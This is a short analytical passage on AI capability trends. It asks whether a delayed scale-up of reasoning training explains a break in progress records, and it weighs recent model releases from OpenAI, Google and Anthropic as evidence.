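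Other developers' records provide the clearest test of whether delayed reasoning training explains the break. OpenAI scaled up this training first, so its progress should slow first and not have a second lasting break. If OpenAI's bend since October 2025 is real, it already counts somewhat against this explanation. OpenAI has since released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google has released Gemini Neon, which has had very good early reviews, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). These models' scores will extend both companies' records past the summer. A rise at Google alone would be consistent with a late start, a return to its earlier pace, or the arrival of a larger model tier. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all improve faster from about the same date, separate delays at each company would be a poor explanation.
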